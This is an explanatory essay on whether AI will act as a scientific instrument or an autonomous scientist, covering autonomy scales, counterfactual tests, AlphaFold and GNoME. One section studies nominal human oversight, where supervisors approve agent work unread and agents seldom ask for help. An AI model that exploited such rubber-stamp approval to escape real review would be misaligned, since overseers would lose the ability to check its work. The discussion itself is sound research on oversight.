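# AI as a scientific tool or as an autonomous scientist: two pictures and the evidence for each

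## Two pictures of what AI will do in science

Scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, when a group at Stanford University built DENDRAL, a program that applied chemists' rules to mass-spectrometry data to work out the structure of molecules. Researchers now use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, search the literature, write analysis code and, in some laboratories, pick the next experiment. They disagree about where this leads. In the tool picture, AI will affect science mainly through instruments that people direct, as they direct a microscope or a simulation. In the autonomous-scientist picture, AI agents will conduct whole research programmes, and people will set at most broad goals and limits.

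A research programme here means the full sequence of choosing a question, defining success and supplying data, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, and interpreting the result to decide what to do next. This definition makes both pictures testable. The tool picture is wrong if AI agents come to choose their own questions and routinely complete the remaining steps with results as good as those of human-led groups. The autonomous-scientist picture is wrong if people still have to supply one of the steps, most likely the question or the final judgement, however good the systems get.

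Much of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns from large amounts of text, mostly by predicting what comes next in a passage, and becomes able to write, reason in words and produce computer code. By itself it only outputs text. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to work through many steps on its own. The model writes a search query, a program or a command for a laboratory instrument, other software executes it, and the model uses the result to produce the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives the agent its tools and memory. It often also divides the work into roles, so that one copy of the model plans while another writes code or criticises. People usually write the scaffold and decide in advance things like which databases the agent can search and which experiments it can order,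 so they may have set much of the direction of an agent that looks independent while it runs.

### AI as a virtual biologist

The best-known statement of the autonomous-scientist picture is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Amodei asks readers to think of AI "not as a method of data analysis, but as a virtual biologist", one that designs experiments, invents measuring techniques and gets the bench work done by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. This is his reply to biologists, who often say that AI can analyse their data better but cannot give them more data or cleaner data. He regards AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, as a proof of principle but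 still a narrow tool.

Amodei's claim is about the years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. A poor research agent in 2026 therefore does not refute him, because it shows only that powerful AI has not yet arrived. This makes the claim hard to test against current evidence, which is a good reason to look closely at the argument behind it.

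Ross King, of the University of Cambridge and Chalmers University of Technology, reaches the same picture through robotics. He led the work on Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments on yeast, so he has a stake in the idea. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that generates hypotheses, designs and executes experiments, interprets them and revises its theories. An accurate predictor does not qualify, and an LLM that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify either. "Any break in that loop returns the system to the status of a tool," he writes. He thinks that if the field reaches its goal, the result will be a new participant in science and "not merely a tool for human scientists".

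Nearly everything in use today is a tool by this strict standard, and King largely accepts this. He says present systems usually work in domains that people chose, with instruments, permitted actions and measures of success largely fixed beforehand, and rarely decide which problems are important. His confidence comes from the observation that machines can already do each component of science separately. But he is more certain than his evidence justifies that integrating them is a matter of engineering, and that nothing about choosing problems makes it harder.

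### AI as an instrument

The tool picture has fewer manifestos. People who hold it tend to state it on panels and in interviews, and they mostly talk about their own experience of using AI.

John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Roy, Love and Metz reported in June 2026, in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic*, that he was moving to Amodei's company. Shortly afterwards, at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting, he described AI as one more object that scientists can interrogate, a tool and a further stage in the process of discovery (Mihai, 2026, *AI Is Changing Science*). Trust in it comes from ordinary testing, and researchers need to know what was in the training data, what the developers held back, and whether the test cases resembled real use. He also said that AI can help researchers ask good questions, so the researchers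 still do the asking. Mihai mostly paraphrases him, and his remarks concern how to treat present systems, not what later ones will do.

At the World Laureates Summit in Dubai in February 2026, the chemist Roger Kornberg argued that "AI is limited by existing knowledge," whereas discovery often concerns something no one knows (Kumar 2026, *Nobel laureates in Dubai*). The physicist Duncan Haldane said much the same of LLMs and added that the best discoveries are often accidents. The biologist Ardem Patapoutian was less sure that AI is limited in this way. AlphaFold now does in minutes what used to take a graduate student five or six years, and he noted that many people think AI will come to create ideas as well.

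Kornberg's objection from existing knowledge is weaker than it sounds, because human scientists also start from what is known, and some new hypotheses can be found by combining papers that nobody has read together. King's example is Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked the two. An agent that can order experiments also obtains observations that no text contained. The objection therefore has the most force against an LLM without access to a laboratory. King accepts a version of it, namely that training a model to predict scientific text rewards agreement with what scientists have already written.

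Haldane's point about accidents needs a separate answer. An accident becomes a discovery when someone recognizes that an odd reading is not an equipment fault. King wants machines to keep a register of anomalies for this purpose, but the hard part is knowing which anomaly deserves a year's work.

Some laureates are enthusiastic about AI, though not all of them expect it to become autonomous. Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist, says in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) that AI went from the level of a junior assistant to that of a colleague in about a year, and that robots will do all experiments in less than ten years. He expects graduate students to design those experiments at computers, so his forecast is an ambitious version of the tool picture. Craig Mello, who won the 2006 prize in physiology, goes further and thinks AI might ultimately run entire programmes without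 human input, perhaps on questions as large as how life emerged on Earth.

Omar Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate, is harder to place. His group builds porous crystals, and it gave ChatGPT a page and a half on its crystal chemistry and the accuracy checks the group needed. He said most of the suggestions were obvious, but a few would never have occurred to the group. After three rounds of experiments, the group had a material more crystalline than any reported before. The work took two weeks, when he would have expected it to take years. This is one laboratory's account of its own success, with no comparison group, but it shows an AI system contributing to the hypothesis, a step that a strict believer in the tool picture would leave to people. Yaghi still does not expect that, within his lifetime, AI will matter more than the humans involved in prize-winning work.

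Stefan Hell, one of Grove's sceptics and a 2014 Nobel laureate in chemistry, says that a scientist has to recognise which finding is worthwhile and then show how it changes the field. Another sceptic, the molecular biologist Walter Gilbert, worries that researchers who rely on LLMs for guidance will converge on the same questions.

### One yeast gene in six steps

A yeast study of the kind Adam worked on shows which parts of research each picture gives to AI. Baker's yeast makes its own amino acids through chains of chemical reactions. Suppose nobody knows which gene supplies the enzyme for one of these reactions, and a biologist chooses this as her question. She decides what will count as an answer, such as a clear and repeatable difference in growth, and gathers the known reactions, the gene sequences and a collection of strains that each lack one gene. One gene of unknown function resembles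 an enzyme gene in another species, so she hypothesizes that it is the one she is looking for. If she is right, yeast without the gene should grow poorly on a plain medium and recover once she adds the compound that the reaction makes. She designs an experiment to test this, with normal yeast for comparison.

Then she has to carry it out. A typical protocol instruction is to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight", but King points out that overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and shaking could mean 20 revolutions a minute or 400. Different readings can give different results. Experienced people fill such gaps without noticing, but a robot needs exact numbers. Last, she interprets the growth curves. If the yeast grows well without the gene, her hypothesis may be wrong, a second gene may do the same job, or she may have contaminated the culture. Her next step depends on which explanation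 she believes.

| Step | Tool picture | Autonomous-scientist picture |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Biologist | AI, within a broad goal such as understanding yeast metabolism |
| Defining success and supplying data | Biologist; AI helps to collect data | AI |
| Forming a hypothesis | Biologist, sometimes from a list that AI produced | AI |
| Designing a test | Biologist; AI may draft it | AI |
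| Carrying it out | People or robots | Robots, or people on the AI's instructions |
| Interpreting the result and deciding what comes next | AI analyses the data; biologist decides | AI |

The two pictures differ mainly in who makes the decisions before and after an experiment. Who does the bench work is a poor way to tell them apart, because Levitt's robots do all of it while people remain in charge, and Amodei's virtual biologist could be in charge even if humans did all of it.

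### Where the pictures overlap and where they conflict

The two pictures can both be partly true because they may describe different fields, research steps or years. King expects the best division of labour to be different for a mathematician than for a structural biologist, and to shift as machines improve, which is also why he grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. One organisation can act on both pictures at once. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes Claude-based agents that take on analysis, annotation and coordination in laboratories that people run. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life-science partnerships, told the magazine that he had been inspired by Amodei's essay, which describes a virtual principal investigator. The partnership's agents are closer to research assistants. The research assistant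 may be a stage on the way to the virtual principal investigator, or it may be the most useful role for the technology for a long time.

On three matters the pictures do conflict: who chooses the questions, what limits the pace, and who made the discovery.

The two pictures are closer on the choice of questions than their slogans suggest. Yaghi thinks that asking the right question will become much harder than finding the answer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the prize with Jumper, made a similar point in a debate with Amodei. According to *Full discussion*, an unofficial transcript, he said that coming up with the question or the theory is much harder than solving an existing problem, and he counted it among the capabilities missing "at the moment". King agrees that people are still better at picking questions that are important and not merely tractable. He also wants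 people to keep the largest choices permanently, since deciding which diseases deserve money is a political matter. The remaining dispute is over choices that fall between a goal like understanding yeast metabolism and a question like the function of one gene, where scientists mostly use their taste. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, reports that Mario Krenn and Heather Champion, in an essay on the philosophy of autonomous science, see the challenge as turning curiosity, surprise and taste into objectives that a machine can compute. If this is possible, the tool picture loses its strongest support.

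Nobody in this debate thinks that thought alone is enough for rapid progress. The opinion article *Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, in Scientific American, points out that no amount of logic will reveal the nature of dark matter without a physical detector. Amodei accepts that biology is limited by scarce clean data, the speed at which cells grow and reactions run, and the complexity of organisms. But he holds that a shortage of talent is also a large part of what holds biology back. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new measuring or editing technique, drives more than half of the progress, and says the same few people tend to make these discoveries. He also argues that many of them could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that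 it could be used for general gene editing. From this he infers that far more intelligence would multiply such discoveries. His forecast that biology will make decades of progress in a few years depends on this inference.

Both observations have other explanations. Success attracts money and good students, so the same names would recur even if luck played a large part. People also remember the one neglected idea that worked and forget the others that looked equally good and failed. King, who shares Amodei's general picture, warns that a million agents producing hypotheses may only create a queue for verification. That warning favours the other side, because if checking is the constraint, more laboratories and better instruments will do more for science than more virtual biologists.

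Who made the discovery depends partly on the answers to the first two questions. Suppose an agent had proposed the yeast gene and chosen the decisive growth test, while the biologist had only asked for something new about metabolism. King would give the machine substantive credit if the records showed that it supplied the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened otherwise. Hell's standard gives more credit to the person who saw why the gene mattered and persuaded others of it. Yaghi expects the people who built the system to get the credit. All three views could apply to the same laboratory record, so better logs will show what the agent did but not whether that counts as a discovery.

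## Levels of autonomy in scientific work

Autonomy in science is the share of a research programme that runs without human intervention. Logs of the yeast study could at least show how much of the work ran without the biologist.

Hours are a poor measure of this share. Suppose the biologist spends one hour choosing the question and a robot then works day and night for three weeks. The robot accounts for more than 99 per cent of the time, but her hour may have mattered more than any of its 504. King therefore counts the scientific importance of what a machine does as well as the amount. He also wants evaluators to weigh each human intervention. Replacing a bottle of reagent hardly reduces a system's autonomy, but supplying the decisive idea reduces it a great deal, as does an expert's unrecorded repair of the machine's reasoning.

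### King's six levels

King grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. He says evaluators should assign the level based on the interventions they observe, regardless of marketing claims.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Runs only the calculations, searches or transformations that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
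| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or searching the literature | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: workflow autonomy | Joins several tasks together and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within one question and a limited set of possible experiments | Specify the objective, the available actions and the operating limits |
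| 4: research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and runs extended programmes | Do not intervene in the process of discovery |

In the yeast study, Level 1 might mean that software analyses the growth curves and the biologist does everything else. At Level 3, she would name the missing enzyme and supply the strains and media, and a robot would choose each growth test based on the previous one. At Level 4, she would ask only for a better account of yeast metabolism, and the system would decide that this enzyme was worth pursuing. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 lets the system choose the mid-sized questions that scientists now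 choose by taste. People who hold the tool picture can accept any amount of Level 3 automation, while those who hold the autonomous-scientist picture expect Level 4 or 5.

The definition of Level 4 has become stricter. King and Hector Zenil set out an earlier scale, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, in the OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*. On that scale, a machine reached Level 4 if it generated and explored hypotheses on its own after people supplied the initial data, and King and Zenil thought only robot scientists had done so. King's 2026 wording also requires a Level 4 system to formulate subsidiary questions, so a robot that works through a single question set by people would drop from Level 4 to Level 3.

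### Who does the work and who checks it

King's scale mostly concerns who acts. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey released in May by researchers from Stanford, Microsoft Research and other institutions, also considers who judges the results. Its five levels depend on who controls the workflow, carries out the tasks, has the authority to validate the results, and bears scientific responsibility.

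| Level | Who does the work | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| L0: human only | People, with ordinary digital tools | People |
| L1: human-led, AI-assisted | People; AI helps with bounded tasks such as searching and drafting | People |
| L2: human-verified, AI-executed | AI carries out substantial parts, sometimes a whole pipeline | People, who also decide which lines of work continue |
| L3: AI-led, human-assisted | AI coordinates large parts of the workflow | AI in ordinary cases; people handle exceptions |
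| L4: AI-autonomous | AI | AI in ordinary cases; institutions may still audit afterwards |

The important boundary, between L2 and L3, depends on whether a person has to verify the results, not on the length of the pipeline. An agent that takes a topic, runs experiments and writes a finished paper is still at L2 if a person then has to work out whether the paper is right. *AutoResearch AI* also places each system at the lowest level consistent with what it has demonstrated. Its table of representative systems therefore contains nothing above L2, so the survey divides that level into single operations, multi-step work under human steering, and complete pipelines that people verify.

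The same machine can therefore get different grades on the two scales. The yeast robot that chooses its own growth tests is at King's Level 3, but it is at L2 on the other scale if the biologist must inspect the curves before the answer can be trusted. Disagreements between published scales can be much wider. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large shared research facilities, uses A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, as its example of Level 5, or full autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* puts A-Lab in the lowest subdivision of L2. The facilities scale is based on whether the loop ran without supervision, which is possible even when its results still need an outside judge.

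These levels are hard to assign, even when people use the same codebook. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) graded systems mainly from computational research and had a second person independently grade ten of them. The two graders agreed on the autonomy level for only five of the ten, although they agreed 90 per cent of the time on which materials the developers had released. Part of the disagreement is probably because the second grader worked from abstracts, while the first had read the full papers. Ding and colleagues treat the levels as coarse labels.

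A single autonomy level has to cover many activities, which is part of the problem. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open language model for mathematics and web search, reports how nine core contributors rated the AI's role in eleven kinds of task on a five-level scale. The ratings ranged from L2, for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, to L4, for operational work such as running experiments. At L4, AI plans and iterates within human objectives. These are the team's impressions of its own project, but the pattern is plausible. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) instead describes a system by who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles physical execution and recovery, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. This profile is more informative than a single level, but a level is still useful for stating what a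 forecast predicts, if the forecaster names the scale.

### Why a high level does not mean a great discovery

King reports autonomy separately from six other properties. Capability is how well a system performs, generality is the range of fields in which it works, and scale is how many hypotheses, experiments and laboratories it coordinates. Reliability is how often and how badly it errs, significance is how important its findings are, and risk covers the consequences of failure or misuse. By his account, significant findings can come from a system at Level 3, and a system at Level 5 can turn out results that are wrong or not worth having. People may also keep a very capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

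Some scales combine autonomy and ability in a single ranking. In *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025), Level 3 corresponds to the ability of an undergraduate or master's student, Level 4 approaches that of a doctoral researcher or professor, and Level 5 surpasses people and works without them. Such a scale has no place for a system that runs unattended but makes elementary mistakes, or for a superhuman system whose owners check everything it does. Both are easy to imagine, and someone deciding how far to trust a machine would want to know which it resembled.

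Separating autonomy from usefulness also prevents two common inferences. A company's announcement that its agent worked for days without help is evidence of autonomy, but not that the result was worth having. News that AI led to a new drug is evidence of usefulness, but to judge the AI's autonomy, readers still need to know who chose the disease.

### Two counterfactual tests

A level of autonomy describes how a system operates. Judging the system's role in a particular discovery requires considering what would have happened otherwise, which can be done in two ways. The delay test is to consider whether the same people would have made the discovery without the system, and if so, how much later. The walk-away test is to consider whether the system would have made the discovery if the people had left once the work began.

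The delay test measures what the system added by how much later the discovery would have come without it. It resembles one of King's conditions for giving a machine credit, but it allows for degrees, since most discoveries would have come eventually. The comparison has to be with what the group would realistically have done without this particular robot, which might include renting another.

The walk-away test measures what people added after the start, so its result depends on when the work is said to have started. People who build the apparatus, write the protocols and clean the data before they leave have already done much of the work, which is why *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* counts human labour before and after a run as well as during it. Even a simple automatic device can pass the test once someone has set it up, so a more useful measure is how early the people could have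 left. A system worked at Level 4 if it would have succeeded with only a broad goal, and at Level 3 if people first had to set the question and list the permitted experiments.

Researchers can apply the walk-away test directly to computational work by rerunning the agent from the same files with nobody present. They should do this several times and report a success rate, because an LLM agent may take a different path on each run. The test is harder to apply to a laboratory campaign, which costs roughly as much to repeat as it did to run. The delay test is harder still, because the people involved now know the answer. The evidence has to come from their earlier plans or from a comparable group that worked without the system.

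In a drug screen, a robot tests a million compounds chosen by chemists, in a fixed order, against a protein that the chemists believe drives a disease. One of the compounds becomes a major drug. A technician testing 200 compounds a day by hand would need 5,000 working days, or 20 years at 250 days a year, and probably nobody would have paid for that. By the delay test, the robot's contribution is very large.

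The walk-away test gives a more modest result. If the chemists had left once the robot was loaded, it would still have produced a list of compounds that act on the protein. But it would not have chosen the disease or the protein, and people would still have had to confirm the effect, improve the molecule and run clinical trials to get a drug. The robot worked at Level 1 because it performed one bounded task. If it had used each day's results to choose the next day's compounds, it would have worked at Level 3, but still on a question that people had set. Either way, the case supports the tool picture, however important the drug.

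Suppose an agent controls a yeast laboratory and is told to find out something new. It chooses to compare the growth of one strain at 27 and 27.5 degrees in one brand of medium, runs the comparison carefully and correctly reports a small difference. The agent passes the walk-away test from almost the earliest possible start. It also seems to do well on the delay test, because the people in the laboratory would never have spent a morning on such a trivial question and so would never have found this out. A long delay matters only if the result does, so anyone using the delay test must judge separately whether the result is important.

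This agent does not fit easily into King's top level. He allows that a Level 5 system may produce trivial work, but his definition also requires the ability to identify important problems. A system with that ability could sometimes produce trivial work, but an agent that never produced anything else would not meet the definition, however little help it received. Up to Level 4, King's scale measures mainly how much people intervene, and at Level 5 it also measures scientific judgement. The highest level therefore depends partly on capability, although King wants to report autonomy and capability separately.

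A supervisor gives an agent a question. The agent waits for her approval of each plan and result before continuing, and she approves them all without reading them. By the walk-away test, her approvals make no difference, because a script that clicked the button would lead to the same result. The procedure is Level 2 on paper, where the system needs human approval, but in practice she only sets the question. If the agent also runs the experiments, King's rule would put it at Level 3, or at Level 4 if the question is broad.

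Approving an agent's work without reading it cannot raise the agent's grade in the same way under *AutoResearch AI*, which reserves L3 for systems that produce scientifically credible results without routine checking. Such approval is no evidence of credibility, so the agent stays at L2, even though the verification that defines L2 is missing.

### When oversight is only nominal

A critic can use the case of the unread approvals to argue against the distinction between co-scientists and autonomous scientists. A co-scientist is an AI system that does one or more research steps while people keep at least one of the others. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) names four things that people might keep: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, physically carrying out the experiments, and interpreting the results.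 Unlike physical work such as pipetting, interpretation is easy to keep in name only, because a person can approve the AI's conclusions without reading them. If approval becomes a reflex, a co-scientist becomes an autonomous scientist without any change in the AI system, and the distinction would then reflect office procedure rather than the science.

The critic can point to how developers build these systems. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, reviewed them and found that most give people a supervisory role, usually setting the goal and checking the output. Ding and colleagues found at least one point for human input in 21 of 24 systems, but they counted supplying a topic as input. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a system with a co-pilot mode, where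 scientists accept or revise its proposals, and an autopilot mode, where it proceeds alone. Co-pilot mode is in effect autopilot if the scientist accepts every proposal.

Emami and colleagues also ran a small experiment similar to the invented case. They gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a report. When the agent had no way to ask for help, it scored 0.39. When it was given a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged to use it, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When it was told to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24. Every question received an automatic prompt to continue, as if from a supervisor who read nothing. Ten tasks are too few to show that asking more often caused the lower score. The single question in the second condition may matter more, because an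 agent that seldom asks will not alert a distracted supervisor to the step she should read.

All this shows that the label "co-scientist" is often wrong, but the distinction behind it can still be meaningful. The distinction depends on which decisions people actually make, so an agent can cross the line when its supervisor stops reading its work. Scales based on procedure miss this change. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), for example, grades chemistry agents by the widest feedback loop they can reliably close without mandatory human intervention. On that scale, a required approval click would limit the agent's grade even if the supervisor approved everything unread. King's rule of counting observed interventions handles this case better. The agent would still not be fully autonomous, because the supervisor chose its question.

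A harder version of the objection compares her with a more careful colleague, who reads every step and approves each one because it is sound. The walk-away test gives the same answer for both supervisors, since the agent would have reached the same result alone. They differ in what they would have done if the agent had made a mistake. The run was equally autonomous under both, but only the careful colleague gives others a reason to trust it. *AutoResearch AI* is therefore right to grade the authority to validate work separately from its execution, though a supervisor may hold that authority without exercising it.

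A laboratory could test whether a supervisor's authority is real by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many she rejects. If she approves a protocol with the wrong control strain, her approvals mean little. According to King, a supervisor needs adequate information, time, authority and competence to do better. Many supervisors will fall somewhere between real and nominal oversight, reading one step in ten or only the final summary, and the record of approvals looks the same in each case. Published claims of human oversight therefore deserve little weight unless someone has tested the supervisors.

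People need not intervene as often as possible. King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, few of which are likely to resemble laboratory research. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better performer, human or AI, working alone. The losses were most common in decision-making tasks. A laboratory with a well-tested agent may therefore have good reason to let it run unsupervised, and it should then record the work as autonomous and remove the approval button.

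## AI as an instrument, from AlphaFold to materials prediction

AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in science, ranks near the bottom of King's scale because it performs one bounded task and biologists do the rest. According to King, before such a predictive system can run, people must define the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and specify how to measure success. Afterwards, people decide what the output means and what to do about it. A system used in this way is an instrument, even if it far exceeds human ability at its task.

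Interpreting an AI model's output takes skill. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) compare AI with the microscope in *AI in Science*. They cite the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that people learn to see through a microscope by using it, until they can tell real structure from marks left by the preparation or the instrument. Biologists have to learn to make a similar distinction in predicted protein structures.

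Whether an AI system is an instrument depends much more on how people use it than on its internal design. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sorts systems by their role in research and classifies AlphaFold as "specialized scientific AI". Role is the right basis because similar networks can serve as an instrument in one laboratory and drive an agent in another. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, borrows mechanisms from the transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs.

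### A fifty-year-old question with a blind test

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Since the early 1970s, biologists have asked how to work out the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. They posed this question and defined what would count as an answer without AI.

Finding a protein's structure by checking every possible shape is hopeless. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, so a chain trying 10^13 of them every second would need longer than the age of the universe. Experiments can determine structures, but according to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, solving one can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers had solved structures for about 130,000 distinct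 proteins, fewer than one in a thousand of those with known sequences.

In 1994 computational biologists set up a blind test called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score, from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within one, two, four and eight ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. CASP's assessors had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Until 2016 the winning teams' averages rarely passed 40. AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020, after which CASP's founder, John Moult, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved. His qualification was fair, because predicting a protein's final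 shape correctly does not explain how the chain folds into it.

AlphaFold 2 takes an amino-acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms. Positions in the sequence that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, and many such clues narrow down the possible shapes. The program can also use known structures of similar proteins, but performs nearly as well without them. It outputs a location for each amino acid and a confidence score for that location. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a free database of 365,000 predictions. A year later the database held more than 200 million, close to every protein then known. DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons and very long ones because of the computing they required.

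The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Hassabis and Jumper for protein structure prediction and half to David Baker for computational protein design, which starts from a desired shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. The academy honoured people for methods they had built and did not credit AlphaFold with a discovery about any particular protein, so the prize is not evidence that AI can run a research programme. It does show how highly scientists value a good instrument, as did Ernst Ruska's share of the 1986 physics prize for his work on the electron microscope.

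### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

Experimenters kept depositing protein structures at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold's predictions became freely available in July 2021. Hill and Stein counted the structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, from 2017 to early 2024, and had 61,638 after removing near-duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. The later deposits were not just a backlog, because for over 60 per cent of those near the end of the period, researchers had collected the data after the predictions came out. Experimenters in general also did not move to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, although Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that finds such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

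Experimenters' methods did change. Most use X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and reconstruct the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. The reconstruction is much easier if they start from the solved structure of a similar protein, and as a rule of thumb the two proteins should share at least 30 per cent of their sequence. When no solved relative exists, an AlphaFold prediction can serve as the starting structure. Among proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, the share of crystallographers using this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By the end of the period, over half of those who used the shortcut on a protein without a close relative reported starting from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about a tenth of those whose protein had a close relative.

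AlphaFold's predictions also cannot fully replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, by Terwilliger and colleagues, which found that roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold usually gives a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached. *Toward experiment guided AlphaFold*, an article from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, attributes this weakness to training on static crystal structures, which miss the motions proteins need to function. Researchers there and elsewhere now use experimental data to guide AlphaFold towards predicting sets of shapes. A less flattering explanation for the continued experiments is that specialists, many of them with tenure, keep doing what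 they are trained to do. Hill and Stein think the steady flow of papers into leading journals is evidence against this, but journal editors and reviewers may share the specialists' habits.

The effect on the rest of biology is easier to see. About 8 per cent of the proteins in a well-curated catalogue already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little information about them. Hill and Stein found that after 2021 the number of papers on the other, unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the solved ones, excluding papers that reported structures. The comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is uncertain because the solved proteins began with 9 to 18 times as many papers each. But papers on unsolved proteins also became much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes a real effect plausible. Published tests of candidate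 drug molecules showed no similar rise in early drug research, though companies keep much of this work private.

Research on zebrafish fertilisation shows how such a prediction enters a project. Andrea Pauli's group had found that fertilisation requires Bouncer, a protein on the egg, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction nobody had known. The group then hypothesised that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and confirmed this by experiment. AlphaFold contributed to the hypothesis, but the group had chosen the question years before.

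Google DeepMind (2025) reports a much larger effect on experimenters, with researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submitting over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures. The figure comes from the Innovation Growth Lab's (2025) analysis of 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. It is consistent with the flat total because novel structures are only part of that total, and because the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold and might have solved more novel structures anyway. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) avoids this problem by covering the whole field. Its analysis of 245,396 experimental structures shows that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. The most likely explanation is that experimenters do about as much work as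 before but spend more of it on unfamiliar proteins.

### Crystals that nobody has made

GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, resembles AlphaFold but works on inorganic crystals. It predicts whether a proposed arrangement of atoms would be stable or would tend to break down into other compounds. Google DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. GNoME is an instrument by King's criteria because, as Bisht and colleagues point out, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

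AlphaFold has had a much stronger test than GNoME. CASP's organisers had an experimental answer for every protein, so they could count AlphaFold's misses as well as its hits. For GNoME, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 2.2 million predicted structures by the time of publication, or about one in 3,000. The rest are not necessarily wrong, because nobody had tried to make most of them, and there is no way to calculate a success rate from these figures, because chemists rarely publish failed attempts. The 736 are evidence that the predictions can be right, but by the delay test GNoME contributed nothing to them, because the laboratories made those crystals without its help.

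The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's claims in 2024. They considered the method promising but found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful, and they wanted such work to include more expertise in synthesis and crystallography. A compound that passes a stability calculation may still differ only trivially from a known one, never form in the predicted arrangement, or have no practical use.

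These objections rarely apply to AlphaFold, because most of its inputs are sequences from living things and the proteins already exist, whereas GNoME proposes materials that may never exist. Hassabis has named three conditions for problems that suit AI: a vast number of combinations to search, a clear objective to train on, and enough real or simulated data. Protein structure prediction meets all three, and its objective is to match the experimental structure itself. GNoME's objective is calculated stability, a proxy for what a chemist wants. Bisht and colleagues note that such a calculation takes hours, while trying to make the material can take months and gives a result that someone must still interpret.

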